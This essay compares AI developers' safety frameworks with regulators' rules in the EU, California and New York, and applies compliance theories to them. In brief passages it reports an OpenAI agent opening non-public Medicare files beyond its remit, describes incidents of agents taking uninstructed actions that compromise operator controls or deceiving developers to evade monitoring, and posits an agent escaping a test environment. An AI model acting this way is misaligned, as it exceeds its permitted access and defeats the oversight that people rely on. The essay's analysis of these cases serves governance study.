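# How differences in safety norms between AI developers and regulators affect the acceptance of oversight

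## What are safety norms, and what counts as accepting oversight?

Companies that build artificial intelligence test their own models for dangerous abilities and judge for themselves which safeguards are enough, but they increasingly have to explain those judgements to governments. The companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are called frontier developers. External oversight is scrutiny of a company by a body it does not control, whether a government agency or a private evaluator. Almost everyone involved agrees that AI should be safe, but they agree much less about how safe it should be and who gets to decide. That disagreement may explain why companies accept some oversight and fight the rest.

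A safety norm is a shared expectation, written or not, about what a responsible organisation does to keep risk acceptable. In a factory with a metal press, the law requires a guard on the press, and a technical standard sets how wide the gaps in the guard may be. The owner has financial reasons both to use the guard and to remove it, since injuries cost money and so does a slower press. The norm, which is separate from all of these, is the expectation among people on the factory floor that nobody will run the press with the guard off. They think badly of a foreman who does so on a night shift when no inspector is nearby.

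In practice, safety norms overlap with laws, technical standards and commercial interests. A legislature can turn a norm into a law, and a standards body can put numbers on it. When following a norm also saves a company money, observers can't tell which motive led the company to follow it. Only cases where the norm conflicts with the company's interest help separate the two motives, and there are few of them.

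In October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the agencies defined both a near-miss and an "SI control incident", an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the term President Trump has ordered federal agencies to use in place of "AI", according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*.) Companies can ignore the practices without breaking the law, and so far the practices are only a proposed norm. They would become an actual norm if engineers at rival companies came to regard hiding a near-miss as shameful.

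### The five parts of a safety norm

Norm divergence occurs when a developer and a regulator have different safety norms or disagree about who has the authority to decide. This definition is too broad to test, because almost any dispute between a company and a government would fit it. It helps to split norms into five parts and compare each part.

Acceptable risk is the amount of danger people will tolerate in exchange for a benefit. It depends on how severe an outcome would be and how likely it is, but lawmakers tend to define only the severity. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), California's frontier AI law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at 50 or more deaths or a billion dollars in damage. This threshold doesn't specify how low the probability must be before a company may proceed. A developer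 and a regulator could therefore accept the same definition but differ by a factor of a thousand on the probability they consider acceptable.

Safety norms also differ on who carries the burden of proof, that is, whether the developer must show that a model is safe or somebody else must show that it is dangerous. With a new medicine, the manufacturer has to make the case before selling it. The European Union's AI Act puts the burden on the regulator at one important step. Under *Article 93*, in the European Commission's published text, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk once the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk, which roughly means a risk on the scale of the whole Union.

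Disclosure covers what outsiders get to see and whether they can check it. A company that publishes a summary of a safety test discloses much less than one that lets outsiders rerun the test. Response to incidents covers whether the company stops after a failure, whom it tells and how soon. New York's law sets a deadline of 72 hours for such reports and California's sets 15 days, so even regulators with similar laws can differ on timing.

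The fifth part is who has the final say when developer and overseer disagree. In the October practices, the US agencies advise organisations to start or resume a training run only when their own leadership is satisfied. Under Article 93, the Commission can go as far as asking for a model to be withdrawn from the market. I think this part differs from the other four in any industry, because it concerns authority more than content. A developer may be stricter than the government about risk and still regard the decision as its own.

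### Frameworks and self-regulation

Developers have written some of their norms into frontier safety frameworks, which state in advance which model capabilities will trigger which safeguards. A company picks a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, and designs tests to detect it. It then sets a threshold and commits to tighter security or a restricted release once a model crosses it. Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions in 2023 as voluntary promises. New York has since made such frameworks a legal requirement for some developers. From January 2027, the largest developers covered by its RAISE Act must keep one and review it at least once a year, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The framework must address third-party evaluation and the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), among other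 things. The company still writes the thresholds, so a law of this kind settles much of what developers must disclose but largely leaves them to decide how much risk is acceptable.

The early frameworks were a form of self-regulation, in which a firm or an industry writes, monitors and enforces its own safety rules. Self-regulation can be fast and well informed because the people writing the rules know the technology, but it can also be weak or secretive because the same people pay for enforcement. It rarely operates entirely without government. American stockbrokers, for example, answer to a private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which a government commission supervises. The AI companies' most prominent recent effort has less to enforce it. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*, AI leaders signed voluntary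 commitments at the White House in September 2026 on internal model evaluations, independent external audits and board-level oversight. The audits would bring in outsiders, which is more than self-regulation usually offers, but each company's participation depends on its own promise.

### Who oversees frontier developers in December 2026

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able, through its AI Office, to investigate providers of general-purpose models and fine them up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explained. Short of a fine, the Commission can demand documents and information, stating its purpose and a deadline (*Article 91* of the Act). It can also evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the model's programming interface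 or source code (*Article 92*). Finally, it can ask the company to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Office has started at the bottom of that ladder. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. He describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Staffing may limit the Office's use of the higher steps. McNeil (2026) reported a new enforcement team of 38, while the advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 supervisory staff for general-purpose AI by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The gap is large, though the two figures may not count quite the same people.

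In the United States, the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine lists the state's Office of Emergency Services as the responsible body. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new office called DIGIT, inside the state's Department of Financial Services, will run it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as The Paypers reported. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the state's Attorney General can also enforce some of the duties. Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported DIGIT's first full-time hire only in September. A new evaluation centre at Binghamton University will help the office by testing advanced systems and reviewing the companies' frameworks. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect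 at the start of 2027, and its distinctive feature, a yearly independent audit, begins in 2028, according to a summary of an article by the lawyer Jonathan Tam.

Congress has passed nothing comparable, and the federal approach is largely voluntary for now. Several bills would require audits, incident reports or tests before release, and their prospects may improve after the Democrats' victory in the November midterms. One bill under revision, the FRONTIER Act, would override state AI laws only where they are less strict (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

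Two government bodies test frontier models but do not regulate developers. The UK's AI Security Institute evaluates models with their developers' cooperation and cannot fine the developers or block a release. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department, relies on voluntary agreements with developers. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth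 of the British institute's, according to Associated Press reporting in 24-ore's *Qendra amerikane e sigurisë së inteligjencës artificiale*.

A regulator can have powers without using them for the public. Regulatory capture occurs when regulation shifts from serving the public interest to serving the regulated industry. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this is normal, since an industry has far more at stake in its own regulation than any single member of the public does. Capture can work through money and the prospect of a job. Cultural capture works through shared identity, status and ways of thinking, without bribes or threats. In an example of regulatory capture from 2006 and 2007, managers at the US Federal Aviation Administration let Southwest Airlines fly 46 aircraft that were overdue for safety inspections, and ignored their own inspectors' concerns.

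Political pressure on a regulator does not always amount to capture. CAISSI's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). 24-ore reports that critics fear the centre's findings could now soften in the industry's favour, while others think closeness to the president might bring it more influence and money. The arrangement would be capture if it served the industry, as the critics fear.

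### Four levels of acceptance

Acceptance is how far a company goes along with oversight, such as a requirement that a factory test the safety valve on its boiler every month and log the result for an inspector.

1. Resistance: the owner keeps the inspector out, withholds the log, or sues to have the rule struck down. Some resistance is perfectly lawful.
2. Compliance on paper: the foreman fills in the log every month and nobody touches the valve.
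3. Compliance in substance: a fitter tests the valve, finds that it sticks and replaces it.
4. Going beyond the rule: the owner has the valve tested weekly and invites the inspector to turn up unannounced.

The levels describe how a company responds to a particular rule, so one company can be at different levels for different rules at the same time. Paper compliance and substantive compliance are the hardest levels to tell apart, because their logs look identical to an inspector who sees only the logs.

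AI developers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. In November 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that OpenAI and Anthropic had done so, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). The Office had therefore sent both companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Virkkunen added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

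Incomplete reports could come from a company that treats reporting as a formality, or from one that reports everything it knows but knows too little. Resistance seems unlikely, since the reports arrived. One official's account is not enough to tell which level this is. The problem also extends well beyond incident reports. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter whose signatories complain that the Act's most demanding duties rest on providers' self-declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results itself. In effect, they are asking for a way to tell level two from level three.

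A company's public support for "regulation" measures none of the four. In November the Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*). A company that makes such a call may be sincere. It may also want a mild national rule to displace a strict local one, or a strict rule that smaller rivals cannot afford, and its public statements would be much the same. Opinion polls are even less relevant. In one cited by Tom's Hardware, 79 percent of Americans put AI safety ahead of having frontier models. That may influence legislators, but it is no evidence of how any developer responds to a request for documents.

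### The question, and its chief rival

The main question is whether differences in safety norms explain where companies fall on this scale. If they do, we would expect a company to sometimes resist an inexpensive rule because it gives regulators a decision the company considers its own. We would also expect the company to comply in substance with some expensive rules when they match what its engineers already think is right.

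The main rival explanation, which is simpler, is that companies resist oversight that hurts their business, whatever their norms. Oversight can add compliance salaries, delay a company's model while a competitor releases its own, expose trade secrets, and lead to penalties.

Differences in penalties offer a way to test the rival explanation, that fear of fines drives conduct. For a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum European fine is about $1.5 billion, while New York can seek at most $1 million for a first violation. If the rival explanation is right, that developer should take far more care over a European duty than over a similar one in New York. If it treats the two alike, it has some other motive, though that could still be self-interest, such as the worry that one scandal would frighten customers everywhere.

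It is hard to tell whether a developer resists oversight because of its norms or because of the cost of delay. A rule that gives a regulator the final say usually causes delay as well, so both explanations predict resistance. Norms may also grow out of costs. A company that has released models quickly for years and prospered may come to believe sincerely that quick release is the responsible way to learn about risk. It would then object to a waiting period on principle, though the principle grew out of its commercial experience.

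## Where do the norms of AI developers and regulators differ?

OpenAI and Anthropic each keep their own safety policy and write separate documents for regulators, so readers can compare what each company chose to promise with what the law required it to write. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, announced on 28 May (OpenAI, 2026), covers California's SB 53 and the safety chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they meet the AI Act. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) remains its own standard for the most serious risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, likewise leaves statutory definitions to "separate compliance frameworks".

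The laws resemble the company policies partly because lawmakers drew on those policies. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), eleven other companies followed Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, with frameworks of their own, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU then built on these frameworks. When a law matches a company's policy, that is therefore weak evidence that regulators reached the same view independently.

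### How much harm, and which kinds

OpenAI's own policy defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The document it wrote for regulators sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, which is roughly California's definition. The dollar figures differ by a factor of at least 200. OpenAI explains that it set its own threshold high so that the worst risks get proportionate attention, and that its other safety work covers lesser harms. Anthropic sets no numerical threshold and uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense, giving existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples.

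The lists of dangers differ too. OpenAI's own policy closely tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The regulatory document adds harmful manipulation, which includes influence operations and election interference, and a broad category for loss of control. But OpenAI sets no thresholds for manipulation and calls its approach "exploratory". The company believes that monitoring after release handles these risks better than testing before release. This disagreement is about how to do safety work, so it would remain even if everyone agreed on who should decide.

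OpenAI copied its own thresholds for biological weapons and cyberattacks into the regulatory document almost word for word, but changed the consequences of reaching them. Under the company's policy, if a model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The regulatory document has no explicit halt of this kind, so the company's policy is stricter on this point.

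Other developers also wrote their 2025 policies around capabilities. Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels" for each type of risk. Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, which depends partly on what other tools already offer. xAI required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests in its tests. That limit measures how often a model refuses, which is weak evidence of how likely somebody is to get hurt.

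The table compares the two companies with the most detailed texts against the laws, using the five parts of a safety norm.

| Part of the norm | Anthropic | OpenAI | State laws (SB 53, RAISE, SB 315) | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | Capability thresholds; the company weighs remaining risk against benefits | Capability thresholds; severe harm starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries | California defines severity (50 deaths or $1 billion) and sets no probability | Risk tiers that the company defines itself |
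| Burden of proof | The company argues its case in a Risk Report | The company builds a safety case before each stage | The company publishes its framework and the state can check its claims | The company justifies the risk; the Commission needs evidence before it demands a change |
| Disclosure | Redacted Risk Report every three to six months; outside review in some cases | Reports at launch; outside experts optional | Public frameworks and model reports; yearly audits in Illinois from 2028 | Model reports to the AI Office; outside evaluation by default |
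| Incidents | No reporting deadline in the policy | Reports when a law requires it, otherwise at the company's discretion | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Final say | Chief executive and one senior officer; the board and a trust in some cases | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee | The company | The company, until the Commission restricts or withdraws a model |

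### Who judges the evidence

OpenAI and Anthropic both accept that a developer should have to argue that its model is safe. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, and a review that a model must pass before internal use and again before release. Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make "a strong argument" against each type of catastrophe. But the AI companies mostly judge these arguments themselves, whereas a drug manufacturer has to convince an agency.

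At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final determination, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, which the leadership can approve or reject. OpenAI's model Astra is an example of this process. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company had paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity and set out stronger safeguards for release. The pause was a large enough sacrifice to show that the process has real effects, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged that Astra had crossed it and chose the safeguards,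 and nobody outside the company had the power to fail the model.

American state law largely leaves this arrangement in place. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, described SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have followed the same model. According to The Paypers' summary, none of the three laws requires developers to get approval before releasing a model.

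Companies and regulators differ more over outside checks. Under the EU Code, independent evaluators test a model by default, with exceptions, for instance when it is as safe as one that has already been fully assessed. OpenAI writes in its regulatory document that it "may" seek such input. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a Risk Report if the Trust requests one, or if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers could not judge its conclusions for themselves. The terms of this review are demanding for a voluntary policy, since reviewers would see nearly everything, could publish criticism, and must have no financial interest in Anthropic.

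The weakness lies in the definition that determines when Anthropic must let outsiders in. A model counts as highly capable when Anthropic concludes that it could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that AI has helped to double the pace of AI progress. In July the company narrowed the second condition, so that the threshold would not count as crossed if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors kept the overall pace of progress steady. Anthropic explained that the threshold should catch runaway acceleration and has proved hard to define. That is plausible, but the company can still change the definition on its own, which it could not do under a statutory audit requirement such as the one in Illinois.

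### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, regardless of what other companies did. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, changed this by separating the measures Anthropic will take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own.

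Anthropic argues that total risk depends on all developers, so if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that he saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

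An appendix to the policy sets out what remains of the promise:

- If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if it has to.
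- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything.

Anthropic's promises to delay do not cover a close race against rivals with weak safeguards. It says it would strongly consider a delay in that case, and it notes in its log of policy changes that it is always free to pause. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals are just as dangerous, it must discuss that comparison in its Risk Report, and the board and the Trust must both approve.

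Anthropic's firm promises cover the situations in which it loses least by delaying, since a company loses little by waiting if it is far ahead, or by matching its rivals if they are equally careful. We would expect this pattern if commercial cost drove the change, but also if the collective-action argument did, so we can't tell the two motives apart from the text alone. Critics object more to the reversal than to the reasoning. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one "massive", and argued that a company that had always meant its promise to depend on others could have written that from the start.

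Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If two companies each promise strong safeguards on condition that the other has them, and neither can check the other's laboratory, both can sincerely conclude that the condition hasn't been met.

OpenAI has a similar clause. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reported that the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that overall risk doesn't increase. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. OpenAI's document for regulators has no such clause. Under that document, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model if the remaining risk is above the acceptable level, whatever its rivals are doing.

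No regulator's text appears to give a company the same exemption. The reporting deadlines in New York and California apply to each covered developer separately, so a developer doesn't get more time because a rival hasn't reported. The closest provision is in the EU Code, which reduces the testing and reporting needed for a new model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. OpenAI cites this provision as one reason for not changing a model report. But the provision covers only models at least as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, so it doesn't excuse a dangerous model on the ground that others are dangerous too.

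The state laws do indirectly leave room for a competitor clause, since companies write most of their statutory frameworks themselves. A company could presumably include such a clause in its framework and then comply with the law by following it. OpenAI has not done so, perhaps because the clause would look bad to officials.

### Capability thresholds and numerical limits

In older industries, the regulator often sets a limit on the risk itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give two examples. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At that limit, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year would have such a failure about once in 20 years. In British nuclear power, a risk of death to a member of the public above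 one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". In between, the operator has to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Each reactor is held to the same limit even if another reactor is riskier.

A capability threshold, by contrast, triggers safeguards without anyone having to state how likely an attack is before or after they are applied. Suppose that releasing a model raised the yearly chance of an attack that kills a million people by 0.01 percentage points, which amounts to 100 expected deaths a year. None of the company policies or laws in the table specifies whether the release could go ahead. The AI Act comes closest, since it requires risk measures under the Code to be proportionate and to take account of severity and probability, but it gives no figure.

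There are good reasons for the gap. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or an engine fails because they have records of many of them. The chance that someone uses a model to start an epidemic is harder to estimate, because it depends on the intentions of unknown people and on the behaviour of a system that may be a few weeks old. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates of AI risk highly unreliable, and warn that a numerical limit would tempt companies to produce artificially low estimates. They recommend that companies decide how much risk is tolerable, use that figure to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the thresholds day to day. They also argue that regulators are the most legitimate actors to set the tolerable level.

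Capability thresholds also have measurement problems. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". AI developers and their regulators mostly take the same approach to numerical limits. Both have settled for describing dangerous abilities instead, unlike the people who license reactors and aircraft.

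### The Medicare files

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

The American deadlines are useful here only for comparison. California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident, so OpenAI would have met that deadline only if it discovered this one on 26 August or later. It took 40 days to tell the government if it found out on 1 August, and 10 days if it found out on 31 August. Even 10 days is more than three times New York's limit of 72 hours.

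Neither law seems to have required a report. New York's was not yet in force. California's law was in force and covers OpenAI, but it requires developers to report only four kinds of "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Three involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already begun. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Opening files on a foreign portal doesn't fit the first three. It could fit the fourth only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI, and the known facts don't establish that.

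So unless Australian law required notice, OpenAI decided for itself when to tell the government. Its procedure allows this, because once the company has checked its legal duties, it considers whether "any other type of external outreach is advisable". An Australian official would probably say that the owner of the files should be told within days, and many engineers might agree. The norms differ on incidents that fall below the legal threshold, where the company alone decides whether to give notice.

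At least 44 of the 84 days, more than half the delay, passed before anyone at OpenAI knew. A deadline that starts at discovery does not shorten this part of the delay, and if anything it favours a company that monitors its agents less closely. OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring, and in November it reported that it now monitors its frontier models in most settings, including every internal deployment in which a model can use tools.

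### What surveys have measured

Published texts show what organisations are willing to sign, but researchers have to ask the people who work there to find out what they believe. There is little research of this kind.

The closest comparison is a survey that is now more than three years old. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) asked 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what laboratories should do, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Between 26 April and 8 May 2023, 51 of them responded. Laboratory staff averaged 1.54, civil society 1.36 and academics 1.16, so the people whose employers would have to follow these practices were slightly more in favour of them. The groups did not differ significantly on any single statement. Across the sample, 98 percent supported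 outside audits of models.

These results are weaker than they look. The researchers picked experts for their knowledge of AI safety, and those who worked at laboratories were probably more concerned about safety than their colleagues. The test of overall agreement pooled individual ratings even though each person gave up to 50, which tends to make a difference look more certain than it is. With 51 people and a correction for testing 50 statements, the tests of single statements could have detected only a very large gap. The results also don't show how developers differ from regulators, because the researchers put government employees in an "other" category and left it out of the comparison.

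Respondents as a whole gave 1.9 to assessing risk before deployment, but only 0.9 to notifying a state body before deployment and 0.7 to letting laboratories scrutinise each other, which were among the least popular statements. They agreed almost unanimously on doing the safety work but were less keen on involving outside parties that might act on the results, though they did favour outside audits.

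*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships, 524 in 2022 and 504 in 2023. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56 to 74 percent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 percent. But 52 percent of the officials felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and most didn't expect to make any in the next few years. These officials don't oversee frontier developers, and their support for regulation in general doesn't show that they have a view on when a biological-weapons threshold should stop a release.

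No later survey appears to have asked developers' staff and regulators the same questions. A useful survey would describe a specific case, such as the Medicare incident with the company's name removed, and ask both groups how soon the developer should report it, to whom, and who should decide whether the agent goes back into service.

### Practices, authority and conditions

Developers and regulators both want risk assessments, tests for dangerous capabilities, published frameworks and incident reports. They differ over who has authority and whether a developer's duties depend on its competitors, but they also disagree on some safety practices. OpenAI and California define serious harm very differently, and OpenAI doubts that tests before release are the right tool against manipulation.

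How much developers and regulators differ over who has authority over a model depends on the regulator. California and OpenAI's own policy barely differ, since both let the company decide whether to release a model. The gap is wider with the European Commission, which has the power to withdraw a model, but even there the companies do not flatly reject outside authority. Anthropic writes that third parties should ultimately determine whose safety arguments are adequate, possibly through national regulation. OpenAI's leaders have said that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Their proposal of 1 December would require companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass an agreed limit, but it does not specify who would enforce the limits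 or what governments would do.

The clearest difference is that both companies reserve the right to lower or withhold some safeguards when rivals are less careful, while the laws give them no such right. OpenAI argues in the same proposal that common standards would let a cautious company keep developing without falling behind, and it complains that it paused training without knowing whether other laboratories held themselves to anything comparable. If the fear of falling behind is the real obstacle, a company should accept strict oversight once the same law binds its competitors. A company that still resisted a regulator's veto under such a law would be objecting to the regulator's authority or to the delay.

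## Why might a difference in norms make a company resist oversight?

A company can dispute a regulator's authority and still obey it, so disagreement alone doesn't explain resistance. Suppose a law gives a developer 72 hours to report any case in which one of its agents breaks out of a test environment. The developer's engineers think this is too short because early accounts of an incident are often wrong, and they would rather report after two weeks, once they know the cause. The company could report on time anyway, report late, or file a nearly empty form on the third day. Researchers have several theories of why businesses obey rules, and these lead to different predictions about what this company will do.

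### Fines and the chance of getting caught

According to deterrence theory, a company decides whether to obey a rule by comparing the cost of following it with the penalty for breaking it, multiplied by the chance that the regulator will notice the breach and punish it. The engineers' opinion of the rule doesn't affect this decision, so a difference in norms shouldn't help predict whether the company complies. A larger fine should work just as well on a company that thinks the rule is foolish as on one that would have written the same rule itself.

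Opinions can still have an indirect effect, because the company has to guess the chance of punishment, and engineers who consider an incident trivial may assume that the regulator will too. Fines on other companies can also influence a company that already complies, by showing it that rivals who cut corners will be punished. This should matter to developers that tie their own safeguards to what competitors do.

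The main problem for the theory is that firms generally comply more than the expected penalties would justify. Economists noticed this in environmental regulation in the 1980s, and something other than fines must explain the extra compliance.

### Legitimacy and fair treatment

The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people follow rules largely because they see the authority as legitimate, meaning they believe it has a right to make the rules and deserves obedience. Legitimacy depends heavily on procedural justice, which means that the authority gives people a hearing, stays neutral, explains its decisions and shows respect. People treated this way may accept a decision even when it goes against them.

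According to Tyler's theory, the regulator has a good chance of getting the reluctant engineers to comply. If officials consulted the company before setting the three-day deadline, explained why they wanted early and imperfect reports, and held rivals to the same deadline, the company should report on time even though it still thinks the deadline is wrong. Compliance is less likely when the company objects to who decides. A developer that regards the release of a model as its own decision doubts the regulator's right to decide, which Tyler's mechanism relies on, and a courteous hearing may not change that.

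Murphy, Tyler and Curtis (2009), in *Nurturing regulatory compliance*, argued that research on legitimacy had concentrated on authorities and neglected the laws they enforce. People can respect one and doubt the other. A developer might find Europe's reporting duty sensible but not trust a new office to keep its source code safe. It might also get on well with officials in California but think their statute is misconceived. The distinction matters in practice because officials can change how they treat a company but usually can't change the statute.

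### Unreasonable rules and the stances people take

In *Going by the Book* (1982), Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan described how managers react when inspectors apply a general rule to a site that it doesn't fit. The manager has to spend money on something that makes nobody safer, and concludes that the inspectors care more about the rulebook than about safety. Managers who used to point out problems voluntarily then stop, do the minimum and contest what they can. By this account, the developer with the 72-hour deadline would submit a nearly empty form on the third day. A company that resents the deadline may also become less candid about everything else.

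A harsher penalty could make this worse. Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, quote the head of an American nursing home trade association, who claimed that a home that thought a fine unfair would cut its spending on meat and eggs rather than take the money out of profits. The fine would then harm the residents the rule was meant to protect. The speaker represented the industry and had an interest in smaller fines, so the claim is weak evidence of what homes do, but deterrence theory does not allow for such a response.

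The Australian social scientist Valerie Braithwaite describes five stances people take towards an authority, which she calls motivational postures. Committed people believe in the system, and people who capitulate go along with it to stay out of trouble. Resisters think the authority treats them badly and say so. Disengaged people no longer care what it thinks, and game-players look for ways round the rules.

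The same disagreement over the deadline could therefore produce different behaviour. A resister argues for a two-week deadline in the public consultation, but may still report on time. A game-player objects far less openly but interprets "test environment" so narrowly that no incident ever qualifies, which leaves the regulator uninformed.

In *Turning defiance into compliance with procedural justice*, Murphy (2016) asked whether fair treatment promotes compliance among people who resist or dismiss authorities. Using longitudinal surveys of tax offenders and of people who had recently dealt with the police, she found that it can. The respondents reported their own compliance, and some may have exaggerated it. They were also individuals, and unlike a tax offender who knows what he left off the form, a developer may not know everything its agents did.

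### Neighbours, customers and the press

Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton studied pulp and paper mills for their book *Shades of Green* (2003) and found that some cut pollution further than the law required. They explained this partly by a "social licence to operate", meaning the demands of neighbours, environmental groups and customers, who can hurt a mill even if a regulator does not act.

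If outside pressure determines whether a company accepts oversight, the result of a disagreement between the company and the regulator depends on whose side the public takes. Suppose a hospital that uses the developer's model would be furious to learn about an escaped agent from a newspaper two weeks later. The developer will probably report the escape within 72 hours, even though its engineers dislike the deadline and the fine is small. If its customers don't care, or think early reports only cause panic, the pressure disappears.

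### A simple condition for compliance

Most of these ideas fit into one condition. A company complies when

C ≤ p × F + R + L

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance of a penalty, F is the size of the penalty, R is what the company would lose in reputation by breaking the rule, and L is the weight it gives to obeying a rule it considers legitimate. Everything except p is an amount of money. Pure deterrence theory sets R and L to zero, while the social licence works through R. Tyler's legitimacy is L, which can be large even when the company thinks the rule mistaken. Bardach and Kagan's resentful manager has a negative L, since he would pay something to spite the inspector.

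Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $47 billion would have to spend $10 million to meet a reporting duty properly, and would face a 50 percent chance of a penalty if it didn't. The $10 million and the 50 percent are invented. Europe's maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover would be $1.41 billion, so the expected fine is $705 million, about 70 times the cost of complying. The company should comply even if it has no reputation to lose and strongly objects to the law.

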